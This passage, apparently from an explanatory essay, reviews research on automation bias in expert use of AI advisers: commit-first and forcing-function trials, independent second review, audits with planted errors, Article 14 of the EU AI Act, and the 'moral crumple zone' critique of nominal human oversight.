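Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), compared consulting AI before and after answering. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some physicians consulted the model first. Others answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. It could then produce a table of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

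In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it second. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6 (p = 0.22), so the trial doesn't show that either order is better overall. It had enough participants to reliably detect a difference of 10 points, but not one of 3. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. That was one of several comparisons, and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

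Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians achieved without AI. That 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second, so part of their later improvement could come from reviewing the case a second time.

The clearest finding is that seeing the physician's diagnoses influenced the AI's own. In two samples of 29 cases each, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not, despite instructions to disregard the physician's input while forming its own view. A physician who wants a second opinion should therefore leave her own diagnosis out of the prompt, for the same reason that an open question works better than a stated belief. She can write down her diagnosis, give the model only the facts of the case, and compare the two answers afterwards. This keeps either opinion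 from influencing the other, but the trial did not test it.

The trial also didn't plant errors in the AI's answers, so it can't show how either order affects resistance to wrong advice. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians, so a procedure that makes people follow it more closely will tend to look effective. When physicians answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's answer. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became significant.

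### Making people commit, wait or ask

Some interfaces require users to think before seeing any advice, a feature psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of these against interfaces that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One forcing function required participants to give their own answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third made them click a button to request it. The advice came from a simulated AI that picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

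When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. Overall accuracy at picking the ingredient was nearly the same (56% and 57%). Accuracy rose when the advice was wrong, but the published averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, but participants found them more complicated to use than the ordinary interfaces. Participants who trusted or liked the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong.

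Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of answering before seeing AI advice, using text that GPT-4 had drafted and the researcher had revised. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded an answer before seeing the recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as low engagement and proposed calling on students at random. Half of the recommendations were misleading in this way.

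The figures for right advice from the carbohydrate experiment are estimates based on its published averages.

| Experiment | Procedure | Correct when advice was wrong (%) | Correct when advice was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | No AI, same questions | 49 | about 40 |
| | Advice shown immediately | 8 | about 72 |
| | Commit, wait or ask | 27 | about 67 |
| Yan | Advice first | 37.3 | 66.2 |
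| | Own answer first | 53.5 | 65.2 |

Committing to an answer first raised accuracy by 16 points when the advice was misleading. When the advice was right, the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated loss on right advice, after adjustment for participants' starting ability, was roughly 4 or 5 points, but the confidence interval allows for a much larger loss or a small gain. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and a panel of experts decided which answers counted as right.

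Commitment raises accuracy by 16 points when the model's advice is wrong and lowers it by 4.5 when the advice is right, so it improves average accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 22% of the time. The carbohydrate experiment gives a threshold of about 21%. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that forcing people to commit on every question could slightly lower average accuracy with a very good model. It may still be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more damage than a missed correction, such as when a doctor is about to stop a patient's treatment.

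Later tests have had mixed results. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT with an added reflection step were slightly more accurate than students who used it freely (75.1% compared with 72.4%) and accepted incorrect advice less often. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought, and they may need the safeguard most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis 60 times a day may soon do it without thinking.

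### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

An organisation can also ask a second person to judge the case without seeing the model's answer or the first expert's decision. If the two disagree, they go back to the evidence. Many breast-screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, although the second doesn't always work independently.

Direct evidence on this safeguard with language models is scarce, but two of the medical trials suggest how much it could help. In the Spanish trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion disagreed with it about 61% of the time, compared with 44% for those who could, though the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit in practice may also be smaller, because a case that both the model and the first doctor got wrong is probably harder than average.

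When the model is better than the reviewer, a rule that favours the reviewer can discard many correct answers. The results of the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues imply that GPT-5 would be right and an unaided reviewer wrong in roughly 40% of cases or more, and that most disagreements would be false alarms. The reviewer should flag cases that need another look but not have the final say.

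Independent review roughly doubles the professional time spent on each case reviewed. If cases take ten minutes, reviewing one in ten adds an average of one minute per case, plus the time needed to settle disagreements. A department could save money by letting the reviewer see the first decision, but the reviewer might then approve it without doing the work, as the reviewing lawyers did at the Illinois firm that filed false citations.

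### Planting errors on purpose and keeping records

An audit with known errors measures whether experts notice bad advice. The organisation takes old cases with confirmed answers, attaches wrong advice to some and right advice to others, and mixes them into training or review sessions. It then counts how often experts accept the wrong advice and reject the right advice. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the operator straight afterwards that they were fake.

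A test of over-trust also needs correct advice, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study, clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). The researchers counted 26 missing responses among those 112 rejections, and without them the rejection rate is about 13%. The study was an experiment, but a hospital could track the same two rates from year to year.

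With 100 planted errors, a department could estimate how often its doctors accept wrong AI advice to within about 10 percentage points. If 20 doctors each reviewed one a month, that would take five months. Adding 100 cases with correct advice would bring the total to about 33 hours of doctors' time, at ten minutes per case. That is less than the 40 hours two doctors would spend on a 20-hour course. An audit like this would reveal a problem, but no one has tested whether it would make doctors more careful afterwards. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* recommends audits and feedback only as ideas for future work.

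Records of real decisions can supplement the audit. A useful record contains the prompt, the model version, its answer, the expert's view beforehand and the final decision. Without the expert's earlier view, the organisation can calculate only how often she agreed with the model. Recording that view might take half a minute. Even complete records can't show who was right until the outcome is known, and they don't stop an expert from accepting a wrong answer. They are most useful after someone discovers an error, because the organisation can then search for other decisions that relied on the same advice.

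### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

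Under other articles, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles a second review, but both people check a match the system has already proposed, so neither has to form an independent view first.

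These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

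Article 14 may not apply to many of the cases in which experts consult a chatbot. High-risk status depends largely on what the provider intends the system to be used for, so a diagnostic product could qualify while a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own might not. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not ordinary research by a lawyer in private practice. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, and therefore most intelligence analysis.

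One weakness in Article 14's wording on automation bias is that a provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, which the results on general warnings suggest would change little. But the article also calls for suitable interface tools, so a regulator could ask for evidence that people using the interface reject wrong advice. Providers could test this with the method used in the planted-error trials. The postponement gives them time to do so, but it also leaves people affected by these systems without this protection for longer.

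### Can oversight just shift the blame?

Critics object that putting a person in charge of an AI system can make that person responsible for failures she had no real power to prevent. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

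Ben Green developed the objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 review of 41 such policies. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. If he is right, nominal oversight is worse than none, because an agency might not have dared to use the system without it.

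Working conditions can leave reviewers too little time to check AI recommendations. A reviewer who must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The physicians studied by Everett and colleagues took more than ten minutes per case, even though the facts were already laid out for them. If the reviewer misses an error, she is the one who signed off, but the person who set the quota had more control over the result.

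The law doesn't have to put all the responsibility on the reviewer. The AI Act gives duties to the provider and to the organisation using the system, including the duty to give overseers authority and support. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The case shows that an organisation can't always pass the blame to its software, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an employee is supposed to check the chatbot's answers, because no one at Air Canada had that job.

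Defenders of oversight can also argue that critics underestimate people's ability to catch AI errors. The physicians who used CORA kept about 64% of their correct answers when it contradicted them, and the traffic light appears to have improved performance further. A person who catches some errors is useful as long as the organisation doesn't assume she will catch them all. The lawyers in the court cases about invented citations had the authority, sources and training to check, so it was fair to hold them responsible, though it wouldn't be fair to do the same to a reviewer with an impossible quota.

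Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit their reasons to public review. An organisation using an AI adviser could gather this evidence by planting errors in the advice and counting how many its usual staff accept, with the same interface and time limits as in daily work. If they accept half of the wrong advice, the organisation learns about the weakness before anyone is harmed. It can then give staff more time, restrict what the system does or withdraw it. If it does nothing, it will have more difficulty blaming the employee who signed off on the advice.
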